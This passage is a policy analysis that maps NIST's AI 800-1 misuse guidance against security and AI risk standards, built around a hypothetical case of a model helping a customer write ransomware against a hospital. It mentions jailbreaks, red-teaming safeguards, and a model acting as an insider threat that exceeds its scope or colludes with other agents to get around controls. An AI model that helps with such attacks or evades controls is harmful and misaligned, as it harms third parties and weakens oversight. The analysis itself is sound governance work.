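An agency's authorization covers only the agency's own system. If an agency buys access to an AI model, its authorizing official considers what could go wrong in the agency's use of the model. The official has no reason to consider what the developer's other customers do with it, so a federal authorization is poor evidence that the developer controls misuse.

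### SP 800-30 and its five-level scales

An organisation needs risk assessments at several points in these steps, and SP 800-30, last revised in 2012, explains how to carry them out. Assessors rate threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact on five-level scales from very low to very high. For deliberate threats, they also rate the attacker's capability, intent and targeting (how specifically the attacker has singled out the organisation).

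SP 800-30 includes an example table that combines likelihood and impact into a level of risk. A moderate likelihood and a high impact, for instance, give a moderate risk. The table gives less weight to rare disasters than a developer of advanced models might want, because an event with a very low likelihood and a very high impact comes out as a low risk. A developer using this table who thought its model was very unlikely to help someone make a biological weapon could not rate that risk above low, regardless of how many people the weapon might kill.

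Organisations can adapt the table, and a developer that uses it to assess misuse probably should. The scales for capability and intent need less change, because they apply to a malicious customer almost as well as to an intruder. All of these levels record someone's judgement, which makes judgements easier to compare but does not provide the evidence for them, such as tests of what the model can do.

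### The ransomware case under SP 800-37

The model's skill with malware does influence the categorisation, because it makes theft of the weights more dangerous, and a high rating leads to strict controls against theft. But none of the ratings in the developer's table describes what went wrong, because the customer never touched the weights, the service stayed online, other customers' conversations stayed private, and the model gave the answer it was trained to give.

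The hospital did lose the use of its files, and NIST tells organisations to count harm to other organisations. In the categorisation, however, they count this harm only if it results from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in their own system. The developer's security team might therefore record no incident, even though the hospital's team would record a serious one.

The later steps could easily miss the problem too. Assessors would check the encryption, access rules and logs, and find that they all work. The authorizing official would then approve the system based on documents with no mention of malware.

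A developer could call the case unauthorised use, since the customer presumably broke the terms of service, but would still have nothing to enter in the SP 800-37 categorisation, because NIST describes the purpose of protecting against such use as providing confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST does list unauthorised use among the things that security programmes guard against, which is a sensible reason to treat the event as an incident and investigate it.

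The developer could also treat dangerous knowledge as confidential information and give it its own row in the table. The model's answer would then be an improper disclosure. This could work for a specific secret, such as a software flaw the developer has found but not yet published. It works less well for ransomware advice that the model puts together from public facts and ordinary programming skill, because no single piece of that information is secret.

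The most promising approach is for a developer to add a requirement that its model must not help customers attack others. During preparation, organisations draw up security and privacy requirements from laws, policies and stakeholders' protection needs, and later choose controls to meet them. The developer could adapt existing controls to meet this requirement. For example, the high baseline includes monitoring accounts for atypical use. SP 800-53 mentions access at unusual times or from unusual places, which can indicate a hijacked account, but a developer could also watch for repeated requests for malware.

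Other safeguards fit NIST's definition of a security control less clearly. NIST takes that definition from OMB, which limits controls to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. A filter that blocks requests for malware protects the public from the system's output, so it is clearly a control under ISO 31000 but not obviously one under OMB's definition. The developer would also have to think of requiring such a filter, because the categorisation would not prompt it.

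NIST has already solved a similar problem for privacy. An organisation can harm people by collecting too much information about them, even if no outsider ever sees it. Encryption does not prevent harm by someone with permission to decrypt the data. NIST recognises that such risks come from authorised activity and lie outside information security, so it has organisations assess them separately and choose privacy controls for them within the same seven steps.

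Misuse by paying customers could be handled the same way. This supports the Chamber's position, as does NIST's statement that SP 800-37 is technology-neutral. According to NIST, cloud services and weapons systems need different controls but no separate risk management process. By that reasoning, NIST could have kept the seven steps for advanced models too. It would still have had to write the misuse assessment and many of the controls, which make up a large part of AI 800-1.

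### Whose risk counts

SP 800-37 includes harm to the public but mostly covers one way of causing it. ISO 31000 applies to harm however it is caused, although it lets the organisation decide whether harm to the public matters. European officials and standards bodies have been dealing with the problem of that discretion since they began preparing standards for the EU AI Act.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* is a 2024 policy brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science and research service. It says that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. Standards for the AI Act have to address risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals, and the brief describes "fundamental differences" between the two tasks. For this criticism it cites an earlier JRC report, *Analysis of the preliminary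 AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023). The brief gives the views of JRC researchers, which are not necessarily the Commission's official position.

The JRC brief criticises the AI standards that ISO publishes with its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It does not name ISO 31000, but the criticism applies there too, because the focus on an organisation's objectives comes directly from ISO 31000's definition of risk. ISO and IEC based their guide to AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, on ISO 31000.

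In September 2024, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* that the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had declined to develop its risk management standard with ISO and IEC. The committee cited the specific European context.

The result so far is a draft, prEN 18228, published in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It treats risk as the probability and severity of harm, and its scope includes the sentence "This document is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations." An annex deals with ISO 31000. The German standards body's page for the draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), shows that public comment there ran until 11 November 2026, so the text may still change.

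The ransomware case fits the European draft quite well, because providers of AI systems have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which CEN-CENELEC note can be intentional. But the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying any levels. It also has a narrower purpose than AI 800-1. According to the JRC brief, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those that could significantly affect people's health or rights, and left out the AI Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models.

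The European draft still draws on consensus standards. CEN and CENELEC, which are standards bodies, based it on established product-safety practice and borrowed terms from ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices. In product safety, risk usually means the probability and severity of harm. The AI Act defines it the same way, and AI 800-1's definition of misuse risk is close to this. A commenter who wants NIST to use a consensus standard might therefore do better to suggest one from product safety than ISO 31000. The fit would be imperfect because product-safety standards assess a product against its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

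ISO 31000 can be defended against the JRC's criticism, because nothing in it prevents a company from making public safety one of its objectives. Several passages encourage this. The definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision can affect, so the hospital's patients qualify. Under the standard, organisations should consider the consequences for outside stakeholders when they evaluate a risk, and should look beyond economic considerations to all their obligations and voluntary commitments when they choose a treatment. A developer that ignores its public promise to prevent misuse is therefore not following the standard properly.

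This is a good argument for ISO 31000 as a tool for a company that already wants to protect the public, but a weaker one for relying on the standard in guidance meant for every developer. A company can consider the hospital's patients without giving their safety any particular weight, and ISO leaves each company to decide what to do when its objectives conflict. Two developers could follow the same process with equal care and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

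Guidance based on ISO 31000 could reduce this freedom by stating which harms every developer has to count. NIST already has suitable wording in SP 800-37, where the authorizing official considers the risk to "organizational operations and assets, individuals, other organizations, and the Nation". The official's role would be harder to borrow, because the official who accepts a risk to the nation is a public servant, while at an AI company that person would be an executive whose employer earns money from the release.

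## Read the AI and software standards: the AI RMF, the SSDF and ISO/IEC 42001

Under NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the ransomware attack on the hospital counts as harm even if the developer loses nothing, because the framework includes individuals, communities, society and the planet among those that AI systems can harm. A company that follows it therefore cannot consider only its own losses, as it could under ISO 31000. It is much less clear what the company should do about a paying customer who asks for better ransomware, and the other documents on AI and software security give only partial answers.

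### The AI RMF's four functions

The four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result that the organisation should reach and leaves the method open.

| Function | Subcategories | What the organisation does | In the ransomware case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | Decides who in the company answers for harm that customers do with the model |
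| Map | 18 | Describes the system's purpose, users and setting, and identifies its possible effects | Notes that a model good at coding may also be good at malware |
| Measure | 22 | Tests the system, monitors it and tracks its risks over time | Tests how much the model helps with malware |
| Manage | 13 | Decides whether to proceed, treats the most important risks and responds to incidents | Adds a filter, closes the account or withholds the model |

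Govern applies throughout. NIST expects most organisations to go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, but they can work in any order and select only some subcategories. It warns that the actions are not a checklist.

The subcategories are worded very generally. MAP 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risks. MEASURE 2.7 calls for an evaluation of "AI system security and resilience". A developer could meet MEASURE 2.7 with a routine test of its servers, or with months of attempts by outside experts to get the model to write malware. MEASURE 2.7 also does not specify which test results should concern the developer.

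NIST wrote the AI RMF in general terms so that organisations of every size and sector could use it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by researchers at Berkeley, concludes that all areas of the framework's guidance seem at least partly applicable to advanced models, and that some deserve higher priority than others. But the developer has to do most of the work of applying the guidance.

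A few subcategories fit misuse fairly well. MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate systems whose outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", which describes the ransomware case better than anything in the SP 800-37 categorisation. MEASURE 1.3 involves independent assessors, or internal experts who did not help build the system. Under MANAGE 4.3, organisations communicate incidents to affected communities, which here would include the hospital. NIST's introduction to Map also lists anticipating risks from uses beyond the intended one.

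#### No fixed limit on risk

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. Where no law or sector guideline sets one, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance itself. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes a stricter approach for high-risk AI, lists this as one of the main differences from NIST's approach.

The AI RMF comes closest to setting a limit in a passage on unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones. It says that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage those risks sufficiently. This is strong language for a voluntary framework, but each organisation still decides which risks are unacceptable. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not resolved how to specify a risk tolerance. This plausibly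 includes a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a company has no obvious way to choose an acceptable probability of mass death.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) makes a related criticism, that an organisation can follow the whole framework and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. This is only partly fair, because MANAGE 1.1 calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. But the AI RMF gives no criterion for that decision, and it has no equivalent of the authorizing official in SP 800-37, who personally signs to accept the remaining risk.

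### What the AI RMF takes from ISO 31000

The AI RMF already contains some of ISO 31000, although the Chamber of Commerce listed the two as separate standards that NIST had failed to use. The AI RMF defines risk as a composite measure of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be, and says those consequences can be positive, negative or both, in a passage marked as adapted from ISO 31000. It also quotes ISO 31000's definition of risk management word for word, and adapts part of its account of risk tolerance from ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary of risk terms.

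For harmful events, NIST defines risk by the size and likelihood of the harm, drawing on OMB Circular A-130. It did not adopt ISO's short definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. However, objectives do appear in NIST's definition of risk tolerance, which is an organisation's readiness to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives".

Guidance that builds on the AI RMF therefore inherits part of ISO 31000. NIST presented its first AI 800-1 draft as building on the AI RMF, so the draft drew indirectly on ISO 31000, the one consensus standard in the Chamber's letter. Pointing this out would have been a weak answer to the Chamber, because the inherited parts are mainly vocabulary and each organisation's freedom to set its own risk tolerance. AI 800-1's own definition of misuse risk is closer to the wording from Circular A-130.

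A commenter can make better use of another passage in the AI RMF, where NIST commits to keep aligning the framework "and related guidance" with applicable international standards. The commitment is not legally binding, but citing it avoids the question of whether the 1995 Act applies to voluntary guidance.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) is much more specific about misuse. It describes 12 risks created or made worse by generative models, which produce text, images, sound or other content. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile. Each action has a number that links it to an AI RMF subcategory and a tag that shows which of the 12 risks it addresses.

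In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group the risks and places six of them under misuse by humans, including those involving weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images.

| Risk in the Profile | What it covers | Examples of suggested actions |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Prepare a test plan and response policy before developing highly capable models (GV-1.3-003); involve national security professionals (GV-2.1-004) |
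| Information security | Help with hacking, malware and phishing, and also attacks on the AI system itself | Red-team the model for abuse such as generating malicious code (MS-2.7-007); regularly check whether people can get around the safety measures (MS-2.6-007) |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, and sexual images of adults without their consent | Set up policies and mechanisms that prevent the system from generating such images (GV-1.4-001); check the training data for obscene material (MS-2.6-002) |

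Action MS-2.6-006 fits the ransomware case almost exactly. It calls on organisations to verify that their systems properly handle queries that may lead to malicious or illegal use, including cyberattacks and weapons creation. A developer that followed it would probably have tested requests for ransomware before release. A developer that also followed GV-1.3-007 would have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk.

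The actions are still short, mostly a sentence or two. NIST does not explain whether handling a query properly means refusing it, giving a partial answer or alerting someone, or how often a model may fail. A drafter borrowing GV-1.3-003 should also correct its wording. It concerns whether "the model may misuse" dangerous information or capabilities, but the Profile's description of the weapons risk is about malicious people using the model.

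The public working group that informed the Profile narrowed its scope by concentrating on governance, content provenance (tracing where content comes from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, which is why so many of the actions concern the origin and labelling of content. NIST further limited the Profile to risks for which evidence already existed, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

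In July 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did. It recommended continued assessment and warned that specialised tools for biological and chemical design might add capabilities that text models lacked. The research tested models that are now more than two years old, so a developer should not rely on it when choosing safeguards for a new model.

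### The revision of the AI RMF since 2025

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for revising the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST then posted a notice on its online copy of the framework that a revision was in progress. The revision was still on NIST's list of Action Plan tasks (2026) in March 2026, and the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 followed on 9 December.

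The version number 2.0 suggests more than a few deletions, because the 2023 framework reserved changes in the first digit for major revisions. A minor revision would have been 1.1. The basic structure seems to survive, since the illustration with NIST's announcement still shows the four functions. NIST had planned a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028, so the new draft is early.

The requested deletions only slightly affect the guidance on misuse. The clearest target in version 1.0 is GOVERN 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The nearest match for climate change is MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and running models. Neither has much to do with weapons, cyberattacks or abusive images. Misinformation is more relevant, because the Generative AI Profile treats it together with deliberate disinformation, which is a form of misuse. Commenters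 on the new draft should check whether the instruction to remove references to misinformation has also weakened the advice on disinformation.

Version 1.0 remains the latest finished version of the framework until NIST completes version 2.0. Subcategory numbers may change, so references to them should include the version.

### The SSDF and its supplement for AI models

The SSDF is narrower than the AI RMF because it covers only software security. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) explains that the framework is needed because few models for organising software development treat security in detail, and companies usually have to add security practices to them.

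As of May 2026, the latest final version of the SSDF was *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, by Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, which NIST released in February 2022. A draft successor, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), contains new and improved practices, tasks and examples. The draft came out on 17 December 2025, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. Anyone citing version 1.1 should check for a newer edition first.

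Version 1.1 of the SSDF has four groups of practices. According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, its AI supplement, SP 800-218A, adds practices, tasks and recommendations specific to developing AI models.

| Group | For software in general | Examples from SP 800-218A for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the organisation | Define security requirements, assign roles and secure the tools and computers that developers use | Monitor the development environment continuously for suspicious activity |
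| Protect the software | Keep outsiders and unauthorised staff from reading or changing the code | Protect the model's weights, and the data for training and testing it, in the same way |
| Produce well-secured software | Design, write, review and test the software so that it has few vulnerabilities | Check training data for poisoning (deliberate corruption) before using it |
| Respond to vulnerabilities | Find flaws that remain after release, fix them and remove their causes | Log and analyse the model's inputs and outputs for signs of security problems |

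The supplement fills a gap in the SSDF, which was written for conventional software. A company could follow the SSDF alone faithfully and protect all its code while leaving the model's weights on a poorly guarded server, even though an advanced model's weights matter more than most of the code.

Both documents cover how a company builds and guards a model, but not what a customer does with it. NIST expressly excluded the deployment and operation of AI systems from SP 800-218A. In the ransomware case, the model could have given the customer good advice even if its developer had protected the weights perfectly and trained it on clean data.

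A developer could treat the answer as a vulnerability and handle it under the fourth group. This makes sense if the customer used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards, because a jailbreak exploits a flaw that the developer can investigate and fix. It makes less sense if the model had no safeguard against malware. The SSDF helps a company find where its software departs from the security requirements, but someone must first have written a requirement that the model should not help with ransomware. The logs that SP 800-218A recommends could still help detect this kind of misuse if staff look for it as well as for attacks on the model.

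### ISO/IEC 42001 and what an auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) compares the standard with the AI RMF and the EU AI Act, and stresses that it governs the organisation's processes, not the release of a particular system.

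The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. They follow the same cycle as ISO's standards for information security and quality management, in which an organisation plans, acts, checks the results and improves. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation compares its own controls with that list and must justify any listed control it leaves out.

Unlike ISO 31000 and the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 allows for certification. A company hires an accredited certification body, whose auditors first review its documents and then check whether staff follow them. The auditors can ask for:

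- the scope of the management system and the company's AI policy
- its AI risk assessments and plans for treating the risks
- its assessments of how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society
- the list of chosen controls, with reasons for omissions
- records of internal audits, reviews by management and corrected failures

Certificates are typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. ISO and IEC have since added two supporting standards. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certification bodies. Schlenoff dates both to 2025 in a keynote for the American National Standards Institute.

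The impact assessment is the part of ISO/IEC 42001 most relevant to misuse, because it must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If a model can write code, it is clearly foreseeable that someone will try to use it to write ransomware, so an auditor would have good grounds to question a developer whose assessments didn't mention malware.

But the auditor would not normally ask the model for ransomware. If the developer had assessed the risk, compared it with its own criteria, decided to accept it and recorded the reasons, it could meet the standard and release the model without a filter. The certificate would show that the company has a working procedure for such decisions, but not that the decision was good, that any model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities, or that two certified companies accept similar levels of risk. Dhiman notes that the standard leaves the definition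 of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

A certificate also applies only within its stated scope, which may be one product or one part of the business. A customer or regulator should ask for the scope and the list of controls along with the certificate. If the company has added its own tests for misuse, its documents should label them as additions so that readers don't think the certificate covers them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends similar labelling for the ethical criteria it proposes to use alongside the ISO standards.

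Certification can still have legal value. Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF as a basis for an affirmative defence, which lets a company avoid liability by proving certain facts. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so companies can no longer count on the defence.

### ISO/IEC 23894, the AI version of ISO 31000

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, keeps the principles and process of ISO 31000. It adds AI-specific advice at each point, a list of typical sources of AI risk, and an annex that relates risk management to the stages of an AI system's life cycle. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 23894 to carry out the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 23894 itself.

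Citing ISO/IEC 23894 in guidance would address part of the Chamber's complaint more directly than citing ISO 31000, because ISO/IEC 23894 is also an international standard and deals with AI. The problem that European researchers found in this family of standards would remain, because the process still centres on the organisation's own objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 also contains no tests for whether a model helps with malware or weapons.

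### A study that counts the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such frameworks leave uncovered. They examined the AI RMF, ALTAI (a European checklist for trustworthy AI) and a British toolkit on AI and data protection. The paper's first version describes a line-by-line audit by five researchers, which four industry experts validated. The team scored the results with its own measures for how severe the risks were, how open each framework left users to attack, how far compliance fell short of security, and what caused the weaknesses.

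The team identified 136 concerns across the three documents. According to Cyber Science Lab's summary, the AI RMF does not address 69.23% of the identified risks. ALTAI had the highest score for exposure to attack, at 0.51, and the British toolkit had the largest gap between compliance and security.

The figure of 69.23% cannot be a simple share of all 136 concerns, because no whole number out of 136 gives that percentage. It matches 9 out of 13, or a multiple such as 18 out of 26, so it probably refers to a smaller set of concerns about the AI RMF alone. If that set is small, one or two different judgements would change the percentage noticeably.

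The study's percentage also depends on what the auditors counted as a concern in the documents' text. Another team might divide the same weakness into two concerns or leave it out. A framework that deliberately avoids prescribing methods will do badly in such an audit, even if the companies using it choose good methods. The study is about security, so its percentage doesn't estimate how much misuse by ordinary customers the AI RMF misses.

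The result is still a useful warning that a company can follow the AI RMF and leave many specific security problems untreated, as the wording of its subcategories suggests. A better test for AI 800-1 would start from known misuse cases and check which provisions of each framework would have made a developer act. It would also help to know whether companies that use the AI RMF have fewer incidents. In 2023, NIST left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to its future work.

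Some gaps exist because the technology is developing so quickly. As of February 2026, Schlenoff listed no consensus standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps without waiting for instructions. Besides advising the ransomware customer, an agent might also look for a way into the hospital's network.

### The six documents compared

For someone deciding which document to cite or borrow from, the main differences are as follows.

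| Document | Issuer | Object | Kind of harm | Certifiable? | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | NIST | AI systems of any kind and the organisations responsible for them | Harm to people, organisations, society and the environment | No | 72 general outcomes, without test methods or risk limits |
| Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1 (2024) | NIST | Generative AI | 12 risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images | No | More than 200 suggested actions, most of them brief |
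| SSDF 1.1 (2022) | NIST | Software development | Harm from vulnerabilities and tampering | No | Practices divided into tasks, with examples |
| SP 800-218A (2024) | NIST | Development of AI models | Theft of or tampering with weights, data and code, and flaws in the model | No | Extra tasks and recommendations for AI models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC | An organisation's management system for AI | Risks to the organisation, and effects on individuals, groups and society | Yes | Requirements for processes and 38 controls, without limits for particular models |
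| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | ISO and IEC | Risk management by organisations that develop or use AI | Effects on the organisation's objectives, which may include public safety | No | General guidelines, with lists of AI risk sources |

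## Compare the draft with the standards, objective by objective

NIST never published a crosswalk between AI 800-1 and the standards companies already follow, but a company or commenter can make one. The second draft has seven objectives and 20 practices, and the practices are specific enough to compare one by one. A company that followed all the relevant standards could carry out about eight of the practices by adding misuse to a procedure it already has. For most of the others, the standards include the task but don't specify how to do it.

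### How to make the crosswalk

The table should have a row for each practice in the new guidance, so that a company can see which ones it already meets. The objectives are too broad for this. For example, the sixth, on monitoring and responding to misuse, includes both emergency drills and cash rewards for researchers.

For each practice, note what the developer would do, then look for a provision in the standards that would lead a company to do the same. A good test is whether a company could follow the provision faithfully and still not carry out the practice. In the ransomware case, a company could implement every security control in SP 800-53 and never look at what its paying customers ask the model for. Those controls are therefore only a partial match for a practice on monitoring misuse.

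In the table below, a match is close if the company could keep its procedure and extend it to misuse. It is partial if a standard covers the task or a related one but the company would have to write much of the method itself. These ratings are judgements, so two careful people would probably disagree about a few rows.

A crosswalk should also state which editions it compares. This one uses AI RMF 1.0 and SSDF 1.1, and "Profile" means the Generative AI Profile. The U.S. AI Safety Institute was careless about this in the second draft, whose endnotes link to preliminary versions of the Profile and SP 800-218A, although NIST had already finished both.

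| Practice in the second draft | Closest provisions | Match | What the company would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Anticipate model capabilities | None | None | Forecasts from similar models already in use |
| 1.2 Create threat profiles | SP 800-30 (attackers' capability, intent and targeting) | Partial | The steps of an attack that the model could help with |
| 1.3 Conduct risk assessments | SP 800-30; ISO 31000; AI RMF MAP 5.1 | Close | A comparison with the attacker's other tools |
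| 2.1 Map capabilities to mitigations | ISO 31000 (risk treatment); AI RMF GOVERN 1.3 | Partial | Safeguards for each capability it expects |
| 2.2 Establish an organisational plan | ISO/IEC 42001 (planning); Profile GV-1.3-003 | Close | Research on safeguards |
| 3.1 Assess the risk of unauthorised access | SP 800-30; SP 800-37 (Categorize) | Close | The harm a thief could do with the model |
| 3.2 Maintain security | SP 800-53; SP 800-218A | Close | Protection against copying a model through its answers |
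| 4.1 Evaluate capabilities | AI RMF (Measure) | Partial | Nearly all of the test methods |
| 4.2 Red-team safeguards | Profile MS-2.7-007; SP 800-53 CA-8(2) | Partial | A red team as well equipped as the attacker |
| 5.1 Implement safeguards | AI RMF MANAGE 1.3; Profile MS-2.6-006 | Partial | Safeguards against customers, and evidence that they work |
| 5.2 Assess the remaining risk | ISO 31000; AI RMF MANAGE 1.4 | Close | The effect of giving more people access |
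| 5.3 Choose a deployment strategy | SP 800-37 (Authorize); AI RMF MANAGE 1.1 | Partial | Criteria for misuse, and a margin of safety |
| 6.1 Monitor for misuse | SP 800-53 (account monitoring); SP 800-218A (logs) | Partial | Signs of harmful aims in ordinary use |
| 6.2 Respond to incidents | SP 800-53 (incident response); AI RMF MANAGE 2.4 | Close | Misuse by customers as a type of incident |
| 6.3 Establish reporting channels | SP 800-53 RA-5; SSDF RV.1 | Close | Reports of misuse as well as security flaws |
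| 6.4 Provide safe harbors | SP 800-53 RA-5 | Partial | Access for vetted researchers, and a promise not to sue or ban them |
| 6.5 Create bounties | SP 800-53 RA-5 | Close | Rewards for finding ways around safeguards |
| 7.1 Publish transparency reports | AI RMF GOVERN 4.2 | Partial | A regular public report |
| 7.2 Disclose risk management practices | AI RMF GOVERN 4.3 | Partial | Threat profiles shared with other companies |
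| 7.3 Report misuse incidents | AI RMF MANAGE 4.3; SP 800-53 IR-6 | Partial | Reports to incident databases and other developers |

The practices differ greatly in size, so eight close matches out of 20 do not mean that 40% of the work is done. The two practices on measurement contain 17 of the draft's 94 recommendations, and the institute added one appendix and large parts of two others on measurement.

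### Objectives 1 and 2: identify the risk and plan for it

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to write threat profiles. Each profile describes an attacker, the chain of tasks in the attack, how the model could help with each task, and the resulting harm. In the ransomware case, the attacker is a criminal with a paid account. The chain runs from breaking into the hospital's network to collecting the ransom, and the model helps with the program that locks the files.

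SP 800-30 is useful for describing the attacker and the harm, but less useful for describing the chain of tasks and the model's contribution, since NIST wrote it for organisations defending their own systems against attackers whose tools someone else makes. A developer would also need several profiles for some capabilities. The institute's example is automated searches for software flaws, which a criminal group and a foreign government would use differently.

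Practice 1.1 has no counterpart in the standards. Under this practice, the developer forecasts a model's dangerous capabilities before training it, based on "proxy models", which are models already in use that are likely to have similar abilities. MAP 5.1 in the AI RMF also draws on past uses of similar systems, but for estimating the likelihood and size of a system's effects, not for predicting what a model will be able to do before it exists.

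Planning is easier to adapt from existing standards. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already assesses risks, chooses treatments for them and keeps records of both. It could add a list of expected capabilities and assign safeguards to each one.

### Objective 3: protect the model

The overlap is greatest for this objective, and the institute partly recognises it by recommending SP 800-53 and the SSDF. Many of the institute's specific suggestions already exist as controls in SP 800-53, including protection against insiders (PM-12), a rule that two people must act together (AC-3(2)), penetration tests (CA-8), and barriers to removing large amounts of data (SC-7(10)). SP 800-218A applies similar protection directly to a model's weights.

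The security standards lack Practice 3.2's rule about halting development when the risk of theft is too high, and they lack protection against the model itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) recommend treating an AI model as a possible insider threat, since a capable agent could exceed its intended scope or work with other agents to get around controls. PM-12 was written for human insiders, so adopting this recommendation would require new text.

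In a footnote to the second draft, the institute defines unauthorised access as an intrusion by someone without permission to enter the system, and separates it from unauthorised use, in which someone with legitimate access jailbreaks the model or breaks its terms of service. The ransomware customer is a case of unauthorised use, so the overlap helps little with the objectives that deal with customers.

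### Objective 4: measure misuse risk

The AI RMF devotes a function to measurement but doesn't explain how to find out whether a model can help with an attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute does explain this. It says developers can start with cheap automated tests, because a model that fails an easy task is unlikely to manage a harder one of the same kind. If the results are unclear or worrying, developers should run more realistic and expensive tests.

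Evaluators should also try to get the best possible performance from the model by improving the prompts, adding software tools or training it further, since an attacker might do the same. They should keep test questions out of the training data. When interpreting the results, they should allow for attackers who could spend more time or money than the evaluators did.

These methods also have limits. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the institute warns that tests easier than the real task are often of little use because the best models already match human experts on them. The institute wrote this in January 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

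Red-teaming in SP 800-53 matches only part of the red-teaming in the draft. CA-8(2) covers exercises in which a team attacks an organisation's systems, and the institute includes such exercises under Objective 3 as a way of estimating the risk of theft. Practice 4.2 calls for a different team to try to get past the model's safeguards and obtain help with a harmful task. A company cannot use good results from an attack on its systems as evidence about the model.

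The standards could have improved the draft's guidance on choosing experts. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital civil rights nonprofit, wanted the institute to encourage the use of independent experts throughout the process, including social scientists who study criminal behavior. MEASURE 1.3 in the AI RMF already covers independent assessors, but it also accepts internal experts, and the center objects to relying on internal experts alone.

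### Objective 5: decide whether to release the model

Both SP 800-37 and the second draft call for a decision after a system is tested and before it is used. Under SP 800-37, an authorizing official signs to accept the remaining risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft does not assign this responsibility to a particular person. Practice 5.3 addresses the organisation as a whole and suggests that it record why it found the risk adequately managed and within its tolerance, but the record does not need a signature.

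Elsewhere, the institute recommends a plan for making deployment decisions and suggests telling the public about the process, but again does not say who should decide. Its clearest recommendation on responsibilities covers incident response, after the model is deployed. The first draft did not assign the decision either.

A drafter could adapt SP 800-37 and add one sentence recommending that a named senior manager accept the remaining misuse risk in writing before each major release. GOVERN 2.3 in the AI RMF, which makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risks, would support this. The sentence would not settle how much risk the manager may accept, a harder problem that neither SP 800-37 nor the AI RMF solves.

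The second draft includes advice on releases that is missing from SP 800-37. The institute suggests a margin of safety between the risk that developers estimate and the risk they expect in the real world, because attackers will keep learning how to misuse the model and avoid its safeguards. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain.

### Objective 6: monitor and respond to misuse

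SP 800-53 already covers part of this objective. Its vulnerability monitoring control, RA-5, includes a public channel for reporting security flaws, and NIST's discussion of the control mentions permission for good-faith research and the use of bounties. A software company with such a programme could extend it to cover ways to bypass a model's safeguards. It would need to change its definition of a reportable flaw, because a model that helps with ransomware may have no security flaw.

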